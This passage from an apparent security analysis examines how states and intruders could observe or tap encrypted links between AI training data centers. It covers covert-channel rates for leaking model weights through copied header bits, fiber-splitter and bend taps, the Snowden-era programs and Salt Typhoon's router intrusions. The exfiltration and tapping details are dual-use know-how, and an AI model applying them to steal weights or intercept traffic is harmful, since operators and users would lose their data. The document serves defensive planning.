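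Later key changes are visible too, because each one creates a new identifier and restarts the counter. If the encryptors change keys after a set number of packets, the interval between changes shortens as traffic rises. If they change keys after a set time, the interval reveals almost nothing, although an exchange at an unexpected time may point to a restart or an outage. Firewalls from the Swedish manufacturer Clavister let an administrator give key-exchange packets a fixed DSCP, which can help them get through a congested network but also makes them easy to identify. Administrators could avoid key-exchange messages by entering keys by hand. Kent and Seo consider this practical for small networks that rarely change, which might describe a pair of training sites. However, replay protection requires automatic key management.

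When a carrier's router discards an oversized packet, it sends the encryptor an unencrypted path-size error message with the largest size that the next link accepts. The message includes header information from the discarded packet, so anyone on the return path can read the tunnel's addresses and identifier as well as the size limit. A limit of 1,500 bytes would be normal on the public internet, while 9,000 suggests a private line, though this is weak evidence. Encryptors that follow Kent and Seo's advice periodically discard the stored limit and test the path again, so the messages can recur.

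Forgery is the greater danger because these messages carry no proof of who sent them. A forged message could make an encryptor use tiny packets and slow the link. The standard lets administrators set a minimum packet size or ignore the messages. Ignoring them is risky on a route that changes, because oversized packets are then lost without explanation. On a private route with a known size limit, the operator can enter the size by hand and ignore the messages with no drawback.

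### How fast a machine inside could signal outward

Suppose an intruder controls a machine inside one of the sites. The encryptor encrypts all its traffic and sends it only to the other site, so the machine cannot simply send stolen data to an outside address. But it can choose the DSCP and ECN values of its own packets, and the encryptor copies them into the outer header, where an accomplice on the path can read them. Security engineers call this a covert channel. Its maximum rate is simple to calculate:

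maximum rate = bits copied per packet × packets per second

Briscoe counts two bits per packet for ECN, or eight in total if the encryptor also copies the DSCP. A full 400 Gbit/s link carries about 5.5 million packets per second if each holds 9,000 bytes before encryption, or about 33 million if the route limits encrypted packets to 1,500 bytes.

| What the encryptor copies | Bits per packet | Maximum with 9,000-byte packets | Maximum with 1,500-byte packets |
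|---|---|---|---|
| DSCP and ECN | 8 | 44 Mbit/s | 267 Mbit/s |
| DSCP limited to four values, and ECN | 4 | 22 Mbit/s | 133 Mbit/s |
| ECN only | 2 | 11 Mbit/s | 67 Mbit/s |
| ECN with congestion marks erased | 1.6 | 9 Mbit/s | 53 Mbit/s |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying the don't-fragment flag would add one more bit. An accomplice who alters the outer ECN field can also send data into the site, at one bit per packet under the original IPsec rules and slightly more under Briscoe's.

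The IETF judged two bits per packet to be manageable, but the rate grows with link speed. With 1,500-byte packets, two bits per packet come to 1.7 Mbit/s on a 10 Gbit/s link and 67 Mbit/s on a 400 Gbit/s link.

At eight bits per packet, the channel carries one stolen byte for every 9,000 legitimate ones if packets are 9,000 bytes long. A 100-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter is as large as its gradient, so leaking it would take 9,000 training steps, or 35 hours at one step every 14 seconds. If the encryptor copied only ECN, the leak would take almost six days.

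These figures are upper limits because they assume that the intruder controls every packet, the accomplice reads every header and nothing changes the fields on the way. In practice, routers add real congestion marks, and carriers replace DSCP values that don't suit their networks. A machine that sends one packet in a thousand would need about four years to leak the same model through all eight bits. But a 256-bit encryption key fits into 32 packets, or 128 if only ECN is available. Copying fewer bits therefore helps protect weights but does little to protect short secrets.

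Fixing both fields still leaves other channels open. If the encryptor sorts packets into four tunnels by their inner DSCP, the machine can still signal two bits per packet through the choice of tunnel. Packet length can carry more data than the copied fields, and only padding removes that channel. Sizes up to 9,000 bytes, in steps of four, give about 2,250 distinguishable lengths, or 11 bits per packet.

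### Government encryptors

The US government protects classified traffic with HAIPE (High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor) devices, which follow a National Security Agency (NSA) specification. These devices can let the DSCP and ECN fields through, the same eight bits used in the calculation above. Some designs built around them also pass the IPv6 flow label, which would raise the total to 28 bits per packet.

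Bypass evidently has practical value even on classified networks. *ECN-Based MBAC algorithm for use over HAIPE* (Elmasry, Lee and colleagues, 2009) describes a way for protected sites to decide how much new traffic to admit. Congested routers on the unprotected side mark packets, and the protected sites respond to the marks. If the ECN field were fixed, the sites would need another way to detect congestion.

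Public documents show which header fields a government encryptor can pass, but not which ones its operators have chosen to block or what rate of leakage the government accepts. NSA's *Capability Packages* gives public rules for agencies that protect classified data with commercial equipment, including rules for connecting several sites. The risk assessments are for government customers, who download them from classified networks or request a copy.

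## State tapping of land and undersea fiber

An observer needs a copy of a fiber's optical signal to read a tunnel's outer headers or time its bursts. Intelligence agencies have copied such signals on a large scale since at least 2003. Most of the public evidence comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013, and from the inquiries and court cases that followed. The documented taps mostly relied on access through the companies that ran the cables.

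### How to copy the light

The simplest tool is a splitter, a small glass part that sends a fixed share of the incoming light down a second fiber and lets the rest continue. Both outputs carry the entire signal, only weaker. The owner's data still arrives, and the tapper can amplify the copy. Engineers measure the owner's loss in decibels (dB):

loss = −10 × log₁₀(1 − share diverted)

Ordinary long-distance fiber loses about 0.2 dB per kilometer, so a tap weakens the signal as much as some extra length of fiber would.

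| Share of light diverted | Loss to the owner | Equivalent length of extra fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 dB | 15 km |
| 10% | 0.46 dB | 2.3 km |
| 1% | 0.04 dB | 0.2 km |

A carrier's building is the easiest place to install a splitter, because the fibers there end in panels of connectors that technicians routinely plug and unplug. An insider may not need a splitter, because many optical amplifiers have a monitoring port that already diverts about 1% of the light, and connecting a receiver to it adds no loss. The same methods work in a cable landing station, the building near the coast where an undersea cable joins the land network. A landing station is more attractive to an agency because much international traffic passes through a single room.

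Tapping the fiber between buildings is harder. To splice in a splitter, someone has to cut the fiber, which interrupts the signal. A tapper can avoid the interruption by bending the fiber instead. Light stays in the core because it meets the edge at a shallow angle, and a tight bend lets some of it escape through the side, where a detector can collect it. But the tapper has to find the right strand in a cable that may hold hundreds, strip off its coating and bend it without breaking it.

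A tap is also harder to notice just after an amplifier, where one percent of the light may be enough to read the signal. Eighty kilometers further on, the fiber has absorbed all but a fortieth of the power, so the tapper would have to divert a larger and more noticeable share.

### What the owner can notice

Receivers and amplifiers measure the power of incoming light. A 50 percent splitter would cause an obvious drop, but a one percent tap causes less loss than many ordinary splices, and temperature changes and repairs also shift the readings. Amplifiers can mask a loss from the far end by raising their output, so the owner needs the readings from every amplifier along the route.

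Engineers find where a loss occurs with an optical time-domain reflectometer, which sends a pulse down the fiber and records the faint light that the glass scatters back. Light covers about 200 kilometers of fiber in a millisecond, so an echo that returns after one millisecond comes from about 100 kilometers away. Because amplifiers usually block these echoes, engineers measure each stretch between amplifiers separately. A tap appears in the trace as a small step, much like a poor splice or a crushed cable, so a technician still has to inspect the site to identify the cause.

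Handling a fiber also changes the polarization of its light, the direction in which the light wave vibrates. Modern long-distance receivers track polarization continuously, so a sudden swing may mean that someone has touched the cable, though passing trains and lightning can also cause swings.

These methods detect changes from the owner's first measurements, so the loss from a tap already in place looks normal. A customer with dark fiber can run all these checks, but a customer with a wavelength service can usually measure only the power at its own ends and depends on the carrier for the rest. Monitoring can't protect that customer if the carrier installed the tap.

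### TEMPORA

In June 2013, The Guardian's *GCHQ taps fibre-optic cables for secret access to world's communications* revealed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was tapping cables under a program code-named TEMPORA and sharing the results with the NSA. According to The Independent's summary of the underlying documents, GCHQ had tapped more than 200 cables by 2012, could process data from at least 46 at a time and handled 600 million "telephone events" a day. The Guardian reported that the agency could store content for three days and metadata for thirty.

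EUobserver's *UK spy scheme said to be larger than Prism* (2013) put the daily volume at about 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes). This seems to be the capacity of everything GCHQ had tapped, and the agency could process much less. Most of the cables carried 10 Gbit/s, according to ISPreview's *GCHQ UK Caught Snooping on Transatlantic Fibre Optic Connections* (2013). At full capacity, 200 such cables would deliver 21.6 petabytes a day, while 46 would deliver about 5. Those 46 carried a total of 460 Gbit/s, slightly more than one 400 Gbit/s port on a modern training link. GCHQ's capacity has surely grown since 2012, but traffic has grown too.

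Each of these "cables" carried 10 Gbit/s, far less than a whole transatlantic cable even then, so each was probably a single channel, which British officials call a bearer. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Privacy and Security Inquiry* (2015), a parliamentary investigation that took secret evidence, counted about 100,000 bearers in the global internet. It found that GCHQ could in theory access a small percentage of them, but in practice accessed only a very small percentage of those because processing the data takes many resources.

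The committee described two processing systems. The first compares traffic on the chosen bearers with a list of selectors, such as the email addresses of known targets, and discards whatever doesn't match. The second works on fewer bearers. It discards the least promising material and then runs complex searches on the rest, and analysts may open only the items those searches find. An encrypted gradient contains no readable email address, so the first system would normally discard it. An agency that wanted to study a training link would have to target that link, perhaps using the encryptors' addresses as selectors.

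The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) records that the British government has neither confirmed nor denied that TEMPORA existed. The government openly acknowledges bulk interception itself, which was then authorized by section 8(4) of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. That section let a minister issue warrants for intercepting "external" communications. The court ruled that the arrangements violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody independent of the government authorized the warrants and because the applications didn't list the categories of selectors. It did not forbid bulk interception, which Parliament had by then authorized under a newer law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. An official review from 2016, which the research project GUARDINT reproduces, found that just under half of GCHQ's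 intelligence reporting drew on data from bulk interception warrants.

Carriers played a large part in the tapping. Open Rights Group's *Passive Collection* (2020) lists companies given code names in the leaked documents, including BT ("Remedy"), Verizon Business ("Dacron") and Vodafone Cable ("Gerontic"). A leaked list from 2010 shows access to cables as far away as Malta, Japan and the Caribbean. Being named in these documents doesn't show whether a company volunteered or obeyed a legal order.

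### Upstream collection in the United States

The NSA has acknowledged its own program, upstream, which collects communications from American carriers' fiber and equipment. Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported in *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's 'Extreme Willingness to Help'* that the agency had relied for decades on an unusually productive partnership with AT&T. According to BetaNews' *New Snowden documents show AT&T helped the NSA spy on internet traffic*, in September 2003 AT&T became the first partner to turn on a collection system, which was soon picking up more than a million emails a day by keyword. In 2011 the NSA spent $188.9 million on Fairview, its AT&T program.

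Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, had already described the method in a 2006 court case. He said that splitters in a San Francisco building copied the light from internet links and sent it to a locked room. AT&T's own staff had connected the splitters, so nobody had to dig up a cable or hide a loss of signal from the company.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has been the legal basis for upstream collection since 2008. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog, explains how the program works. A special court approves its rules each year, and the attorney general and the director of national intelligence can then order communications companies to help. The targets must be foreigners whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad.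 The law also forbids deliberately collecting a communication if the agency knows that the sender and every recipient are in the United States. That would rule out the traffic between Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, but it binds only the US government.

For years the NSA also collected messages that merely mentioned a target, such as those with the target's email address in the text. It could do this only where it could read the contents. The agency stopped in 2017, and Congress permanently banned the practice in 2024. The same law widened the definition of companies that must assist to include service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The government told the watchdog that it has applied this wider definition in a limited way.

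Section 702 was automatically repealed on June 12, 2026, but existing court approvals and orders to companies remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court last approved the program on March 17, 2026, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, so collection can continue until March 2027. If Congress passes nothing by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

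### MUSCULAR and the private links

MUSCULAR is the closest precedent for tapping a training link, because it copied traffic that Yahoo and Google were each sending between their own data centers. The Washington Post revealed it in October 2013 in a story that The Tico Times also published as *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013). The NSA and GCHQ ran the project together and copied "entire data flows" from undisclosed interception points, according to the extract Statewatch published under the same title.

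The companies encrypted many of their users' connections, but the data traveled unencrypted on the fiber between their buildings. Iowa Public Radio reported that the operation sent back 181,280,466 new records in the 30 days to January 9, 2013, or about six million a day. The records ranged from metadata, such as who had emailed whom, to text, audio and video.

The British operators let the NSA supply 100,000 search terms, more than twice as many as it used in PRISM, its program for obtaining data from internet companies under court supervision. According to the Post extract in La Quadrature du Net's *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say*, even that many terms could not easily explain the millions of records a day. The agency may have kept more records than targeting individuals would produce, though a common search term can also match many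 messages.

The agencies collected the data outside the United States as it traveled to Google and Yahoo servers abroad, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* (2013). American surveillance abroad generally falls under Executive Order 12333 and needs no approval from the court that supervises Section 702. The Brennan Center (2023) noted that more than thirty organizations wanted Congress to add legal safeguards for Americans whose communications this surveillance picks up.

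Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013) quoted Google's chief legal officer as "outraged" that the government had intercepted data from "our private fiber networks". But the Post reported that an unnamed telecommunications company had provided the access. The published evidence fits a tap inside a carrier's building at least as well as the secret splice in a remote place that the press's phrase "broken into" may suggest.

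### How the companies responded

Google had begun speeding up the encryption of its links between data centers before the MUSCULAR story appeared. In March 2014 it announced that it encrypted every Gmail message moving between them. Yahoo finished encrypting its links the same month. Microsoft had promised in December 2013 to encrypt customer content between its data centers by the end of 2014.

This encryption hid almost everything that MUSCULAR had been collecting. The agencies could no longer search the traffic for names or keywords, or collect records of who had emailed whom, because the tunnel encrypts an email's sender and recipient along with its text. A tap on the fiber could still show that two data centers were exchanging a lot of data, but that reveals almost nothing about any one of an email company's hundreds of millions of users. On a training link, however, the observer wants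 to know about the job producing the traffic rather than about individual users.

Agencies could still demand the data from the companies, try to steal the encryption keys, or break into the machines at either end, where the data is unencrypted. All three are riskier or more visible to the company than copying the light in a fiber.

### What a tap yields today

Someone who taps a well-encrypted link gets a copy of the ciphertext (the encrypted data) and whatever metadata the outermost layer of encryption leaves visible. This metadata usually includes the endpoints and the size and timing of every packet, but much less is visible if optical encryption also covers the filler between packets.

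Recording this metadata takes very little space. Storing an eight-byte count of the traffic every millisecond produces about 0.7 gigabytes a day, or 69 gigabytes over a 100-day training run, which fits on a memory card. Storing the ciphertext takes far more. If the sites exchange a 200-gigabyte gradient every fourteen seconds, one direction produces 1.2 petabytes a day and 123 petabytes over the run, or about 4,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. A state could afford that for one important link, but is unlikely to do it for every link it can reach.

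Agencies store ciphertext in the hope of decrypting it later. A 2014 US statute sets a general five-year limit on how long they can keep Americans' private communications collected without a court order, but it exempts encrypted communications.

A tapper who stores encrypted traffic might eventually decrypt it by stealing the key or finding a flaw in the encryptor. As far as cryptographers know, a large quantum computer would not break AES with a 256-bit key, but it could break the older public-key methods that many encryptors use to agree on that key. A tapper who had also recorded the key-exchange messages could then recover the key and decrypt the stored traffic. Operators can prevent this by using quantum-resistant key exchange, or by deriving the key partly from a secret that they deliver to both sites by hand.

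Old gradients lose commercial value as better models appear, and an eavesdropper would also need the starting weights and details of the training method to turn them into a working model. A saved checkpoint of the model, sent through the same tunnel, would be more valuable. An eavesdropper can use metadata immediately, without decrypting anything.

### Taps on the seabed

The British programs in SiliconANGLE's *How The NSA Taps Undersea Fiber Optic Cables* (2013) intercepted cables where they came ashore, although headlines like this one can suggest that agencies tap them under water. The published documents on TEMPORA, upstream and MUSCULAR don't describe a fiber tap on the seabed.

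In the 1970s, American divers placed recording devices on a Soviet copper cable in the Sea of Okhotsk and returned regularly to collect the tapes. An electrical signal in copper creates a magnetic field that a device can pick up from outside the cable. Light in a fiber doesn't produce such a field, so a tapper has to open the cable and reach the glass. News reports have long credited the submarine USS Jimmy Carter with the ability to do this, but the US Navy has not confirmed it.

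Tapping an undersea cable would be difficult. Long cables carry thousands of volts to power their amplifiers, and an electrical fault could alert the owner. The tapper would also have to retrieve the data. One 400 Gbit/s channel running at full rate produces 4.3 petabytes a day, too much for a device on the seabed to store for long, and sending it ashore would require another cable. Storing and retrieving the data would be much easier for traffic analysis, since a device that only measured a channel's load could store months of readings. Nobody has shown that such a device exists, and it would not help monitor a link between two inland sites.

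### Rules for landing stations and foreign equipment

Governments that have tapped cables at landing stations now worry that other states could do the same. In August 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses undersea cables that land in the country, adopted stricter rules. It now presumes that companies controlled by a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China and Russia, don't qualify for a license. Applicants must also promise not to use equipment on the FCC's list of security risks, which includes products from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE.

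The FCC also restricted new leases that would let adversary-controlled companies install or manage the terminal equipment of cables that land in the United States. This equipment converts electrical signals to light and back, so whoever manages it may be able to copy traffic or measure its load without adding a splitter. Banning risky suppliers helps, but it doesn't stop intruders from taking over approved equipment, as the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon did with carriers' routers.

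The rules cover only one end of an international cable. The other end is in another country, whose laws may require the station's operator to help the local intelligence agency. The licenses also don't cover land routes between American data centers, so the owner of such a link has to check the carriers, huts and equipment along it through its own contracts and inspections.

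## Salt Typhoon and the view from inside a carrier

Someone who controls a carrier's router can count, copy and redirect the traffic passing through it without touching the fiber. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, gained this kind of control inside some of the world's largest carriers. The press revealed the intrusions in the fall of 2024. The NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the fullest official account, the advisory *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide to Feed Global Espionage* (2025), and agencies from twelve other countries also signed it.

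China denies involvement. A foreign ministry spokesman said the country had no interest in using cyberspace to interfere in other countries' affairs, according to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Caught Hackers Early, Averting Data Leak* (2024).

### Who the intruders reached, and for how long

The advisory dates the activity to at least 2021 and places it in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and elsewhere. It links the intruders to three Chinese companies that sell services to the army and the Ministry of State Security. The agencies avoid the name Salt Typhoon, because the activity they tracked only partly overlaps with what security companies call by that name. Published counts of victims may therefore cover slightly different activity.

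In early December 2024, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Salt Typhoon had breached at least eight American telecom companies. Galante, in *Opening Statement*, told a House committee that the intruders had breached "multiple layers" of at least nine carriers' networks. AT&T, Verizon and Lumen were among them, and SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) adds Charter, Windstream and the satellite company Viasat. In August 2025 the FBI counted at least 200 companies in 80 countries, according to the Wikipedia article *Salt Typhoon*. That figure is much larger partly because it isn't limited to American carriers.

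The intruders took customers' call records and the private communications of some people in government and politics. They also copied information about court-ordered wiretaps, and The Washington Times (2025) cites a Congressional Research Service finding that they broke into the networks used for these wiretaps. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in CyberGuy's *T-Mobile hacked by Chinese cyber espionage in major attack on US telecoms*, they also collected internet traffic and had access for "months or longer". The carriers have not published dates for each intrusion, so the 2021 starting point doesn't show how long the group spent in any one network.

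The agencies found that the intruders had considerable success exploiting publicly known software flaws, and found no evidence that they used previously unknown ones. In many cases, though, investigators still don't know how the group first got in.

### What a router offers that a tap does not

Routers log the traffic they handle in flow records. Each record covers a group of packets with the same source, destination and protocol, and shows when the group started and stopped and how many packets and bytes it contained. Carriers use these records to plan capacity and investigate attacks. An IPsec tunnel between two sites appears in the records as one flow in each direction.

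Busy routers often examine only a sample of packets, such as one in 1,000, and scale up the result. The 200-gigabyte gradient in the earlier example fills about 22 million packets, so the sample would contain about 22,000. The typical random error would be about 0.7 percent, or 1.3 gigabytes, so sampling does little to hide the volume of a training run.

Flow records are less precise about time. If the router writes one record a minute for a long-running flow, each record covers about four of the fourteen-second training steps, so individual steps can't be distinguished. The start of the run, any long pause and the total volume are still visible. At 50 bytes a record, the log for one direction of a 100-day run would be about 7 megabytes.

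Carriers may keep such logs for weeks or months, so an intruder who breaks in halfway through a run could recover part of its history. A fiber tap only records traffic sent after it is installed. The advisory lists "customer records and metadata" among the data these intruders collected, which is broad enough to include flow records, but it doesn't name them specifically. It does recommend that defenders use flow records to find intruders.

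The second advantage is knowing which traffic belongs to whom. Someone tapping a fiber has to find the right strand, whereas a router's configuration file often labels each port with a customer's name and circuit number. The intruders collected configuration files, routing tables, network diagrams, equipment inventories and lists of suppliers. They also took settings for MPLS (Multiprotocol Label Switching), which carriers use to steer traffic along chosen paths and keep customers' traffic apart. Together, these files could show which two buildings a customer has connected, at what speed and by which route, and could help an attacker choose where to cut a cable.

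An intruder who wants more detail can turn on mirroring, a maintenance feature that copies selected traffic to another port or across the network to another machine. Many routers can also capture packets into their own memory. NSA, CISA and FBI report both techniques, including captures from "specific ISP customer networks". In the one case they describe at length, the intruders were probably trying to capture network administrators' logins, and defenders stopped them before they went further. Password theft is the best-documented purpose of such captures, though they could have had others.

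Mirroring a training link in full would be conspicuous, because one gradient every fourteen seconds averages 114 Gbit/s in each direction and the intruder would have to move all of it across the carrier's network. The router's memory is too small to hold the traffic instead. The capture in the advisory's case study used a 100-megabyte buffer, which a full 400 Gbit/s link would fill in two milliseconds. Keeping only the first 64 bytes of each packet would reduce the average to about 0.8 Gbit/s, which is easier to hide in a large network. For an intruder interested only in traffic volume, the carrier's own flow records require fewer resources and attract less attention than mirroring full or truncated packets.

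Unlike a passive tap, a compromised router can change the traffic's path. The intruders updated routing tables to send traffic through equipment they controlled. Anyone with that access can also drop or delay a customer's packets.

The customer has little chance of noticing a mirror, because it takes no light from the fiber and the original packets arrive as usual. A detour is easier to detect, because the longer route adds delay that the customer can measure between its own encryptors. Carriers also reroute traffic for innocent reasons, so the customer would still have to ask why the route changed.

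### What an intruder learns about one customer's link

An intruder's view depends on the service the customer has bought. A wavelength service bypasses the carrier's routers, so an intruder would need access to the optical switches or the system that manages them. The intrusions described in the advisory mainly involve routers.

| | Encrypted tunnel across the carrier's routers | Wavelength service |
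|---|---|---|
| Customer and endpoints | Port labels, customer records and the tunnel's outer header | Circuit records |
| Route and any backup | Routing tables and MPLS settings | Records of the optical path |
| Capacity | Port speed and contracted rate | Data rate of the wavelength |
| Volume over time | Flow records and port counters, including past ones if the carrier keeps them | Packet counters on the customer's port, if the equipment has them; nothing if the customer has already encrypted the filler |
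| Size and timing of each packet | Yes, by mirroring or capture | Only with equipment that can copy the signal, and only if the filler is readable |
| Outages | Port logs | Alarms and light levels |
| Content | No, without the key | No, without the key |
| Interference | Can drop, delay or reroute packets | Can switch the wavelength off or move it to another path |

With dark fiber, an intruder in the carrier's systems may find little more than the customer's name, the route and repair records.

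The table assumes that the customer encrypts the data before the carrier receives it, which isn't always the case. Carriers often supply and manage a router inside the customer's building, and the advisory names these "customer edge" routers among the group's targets. If such a router does the encrypting, an intruder who controls it can read the data before it is encrypted. A company training a model can avoid this by using its own encryptor, with keys the carrier never holds, to encrypt the data before it reaches any equipment the carrier manages.

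### How T-Mobile found an impostor

T-Mobile's case shows what can happen to a company that leases a link from a compromised carrier. Jeff Simon, then T-Mobile's security chief, disclosed in *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies* (2024) that attackers had tried to enter the company's systems through another provider's network. He told Cybersecurity Dive that T-Mobile used the other provider to carry traffic and had never given that provider's staff access to its systems. He said the attackers "took advantage of how typical communications across networks works" rather than exploiting a software flaw.

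PhoneArena (2026) retells further details that T-Mobile gave Bloomberg in 2026. Staff noticed suspicious traffic between a T-Mobile device near the company's headquarters and a T-Mobile router in California. They found that the California router was switched off and that the traffic was coming from another provider's router in Chicago, which someone had disguised as the California one. Simon and his colleagues drove to the data center near headquarters and cut the device's cable with scissors. They later examined the device in isolation, but it was too late to learn anything about the attackers.

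An encrypted tunnel should defeat this kind of impersonation, because a router that copies another router's address still lacks that router's key. T-Mobile hasn't explained how its devices identified one another, and TeleSemana (2026) notes that the company's November 2026 security report has too little technical detail for outsiders to reconstruct the attack. That report attributes the intrusion to Salt Typhoon. In 2024 Simon said T-Mobile couldn't identify the attacker, and the company hasn't published its reasons for the later attribution.

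### Whether the intruders have gone

T-Mobile's claim to have expelled the attackers is relatively strong. Simon said the company found them in under ten days, they had tried to reach less than 1 percent of its routers, and outside specialists had reviewed detailed logs covering the whole period. He acknowledged that a capable attacker might return.

Other carriers had a harder task. In early December 2024, officials from the FBI and CISA could not say whether anyone had removed the group from any network it had entered. At the end of that month, Fortune (2024) quoted AT&T as saying it was "monitoring and remediating" its networks. Within days, AT&T and Verizon announced that their networks were secure.

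Those announcements are difficult to check. As Simon understood it, the group may have spent years inside some carriers. He said that after so long it is very hard to discover how the attackers first got in. Without knowing that, he said, a carrier can't be confident that it has shut them out. NSA, CISA and FBI describe intruders who keep several ways back into a network, erase logs, and break into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone has noticed them. Closing one entrance may only warn them, so the agencies advise finding every entrance first and closing them all at once.

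According to CISA (2025), the investigations behind the advisory ran as late as July 2025, seven months after the carriers' announcements, and the agency's press release called the activity "ongoing". Neither document states that AT&T or Verizon was still compromised. The carriers' own reviews don't settle the question for the public either. According to a letter described in *Salt Typhoon*, two companies hired the security firm Mandiant to assess their systems, but Mandiant did not hand over the results when asked. The same article reports that investigators attributed intrusions at several House committees in December 2025 to the group, so it has not stopped operating.

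A customer can't verify that its carrier hasn't been compromised, so it is safer to design the link as if an attacker were inside the carrier's routers.

### The Chinese carriers that stayed

Chinese state companies also have equipment in American data centers, and they did not have to break into anything to put it there. The House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (August 4, 2026) examines China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. The committee subpoenaed company records, interviewed eight employees and analyzed routing data. Between 2019 and 2022 the FCC denied or revoked the companies' licenses to sell regulated telecom services, but it lacked the power to make them remove their equipment.

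China Telecom still had equipment at ten sites in seven metropolitan areas, and about a quarter of its American transmission hardware came from Huawei. China Mobile's records listed 27 American facilities with a total capacity of up to 1,380 Gbit/s, equivalent to about 3.5 of the 400 Gbit/s ports used as examples here. Parent companies in China or Hong Kong controlled much of the subsidiaries' technical work.

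Many of these sites are in buildings where dozens of networks connect to one another, sometimes including those of large American technology companies. Renting a cage in such a building doesn't let a carrier read the fiber in the next cage. The carrier sees traffic only if another network hands it over or someone tampers with the wiring.

Traffic can also reach a carrier by misdirection. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and many accept these announcements without checking them. If a network announces addresses that belong to someone else, it may receive some of the traffic meant for them. The committee counted 108,891 such events between January 2018 and May 2025, in which networks associated with China or Hong Kong announced American addresses. These events affected at least 477 American networks.

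That works out at about forty events a day, and the committee acknowledges that some were mistakes. A false announcement diverts traffic only from networks that accept it, so the total doesn't show how much data was diverted. China Telecom's American subsidiary kept no traffic-flow logs, so it was impossible to reconstruct what had happened there.

The committee's most direct evidence linking the companies to Salt Typhoon is also weak. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) highlights the committee's finding that China Mobile's network appeared on routes to the hackers' servers. The committee counted it there at least 192 times over four days in September 2024. But a large carrier's network appears on routes to many servers, whoever is using them, so the number means little without a similar count for ordinary servers. The committee does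 not claim that China Mobile's American staff knew of the hacking. Chinese officials and state media contest the report, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing Contests House Salt Typhoon Report as Congress Weighs a Wider Cleanup*.

A training link's exposure depends on how its packets travel. If an IPsec tunnel crosses the public internet, a false BGP announcement could divert it through another network, which could then see the traffic's metadata and discard packets. This doesn't work on a wavelength or dark fiber, because internet routers don't choose their paths. The committee wants Congress to authorize and fund the removal of the riskiest equipment, and to require logging until it is removed.

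### A warning from June 2022

CISA commissioned a report on weaknesses in American telecom networks more than two years before the public learned of Salt Typhoon. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, quotes the report's finding of "major structural vulnerabilities" and its warning that attackers could easily compromise the networks from anywhere in the world. CISA withheld the report for four years. The privacy group EPIC requested it in 2024, then sued, and the report became public on November 19, 2026.

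Senator Ron Wyden, who had pressed for the report's release, argues that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to set mandatory security standards and prevent the hacks. That is only partly convincing, because the advisory dates the intruders' activity to at least 2021, before CISA received the report. One weakness the report identified was SS7, an old system that phone networks use to exchange information about calls and texts. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to break in. Mandatory standards might still have shortened the intrusions, especially if they had required carriers to fix known flaws in their routers.

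### No public sign of spying on AI links

No public finding shows that Salt Typhoon watched an AI company's links. The advisory names telecommunications, government, transportation, lodging and military networks as targets, though it says the list is incomplete. The data the group is known to have taken fits an interest in whom people call, where they go and whom the government is wiretapping. Sizov (2026), writing for a Ukrainian news site, includes data-center providers among the hundreds of companies breached, but does not mention AI.

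Lumen, which has fiber contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic, was among the carriers Salt Typhoon breached. Traffic on dark fiber would not pass through Lumen's routers, but its records of customers and routes could still interest an intruder, and the advisory shows that Salt Typhoon collects such records from carriers. Nobody has published evidence that the group took Lumen's fiber records.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. Copying a file of flow records leaves far fewer traces than diverting traffic, these intruders delete logs, and the carriers have disclosed little about what they found. An investigator looking for stolen call records might also have no reason to check whether someone had viewed one business customer's traffic volume.

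## What traffic volume and timing reveal about a training run

An observer who can measure a training link's load knows how many bytes cross in each direction and when. If one training run produces nearly all of that traffic and does nearly the same thing at every step, the observer can try to infer details of the model from the traffic bursts. Optical encryption that also covers the filler between packets prevents someone tapping the fiber from doing this.

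### Why training traffic repeats

Engineers decide how to divide a model and its data among the chips before a run starts, and the division normally stays fixed. Each step then puts the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the same layers, so the chips exchange messages of the same sizes in the same order. In *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated the traffic of GPT-style models with 39 to 145 billion parameters using only the models' design and the division of work, and their results closely matched the traffic they measured. They also recorded what one GPU sent during a step of the largest model and found that it alternated between sending and computing in periods of consistent length.

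*Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) includes a real trace of an 18-billion-parameter model training on 256 GPUs. Groups of data flows competed for the same network links 65,870 times, but in only 1,488 distinct patterns. According to *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), training traffic is predictable even in detail, unlike ordinary cloud traffic, which is predictable in bulk but random in detail. However, *HyGra* (2026) describes fluctuations at the beginning of training and during bursts, before the load settles.

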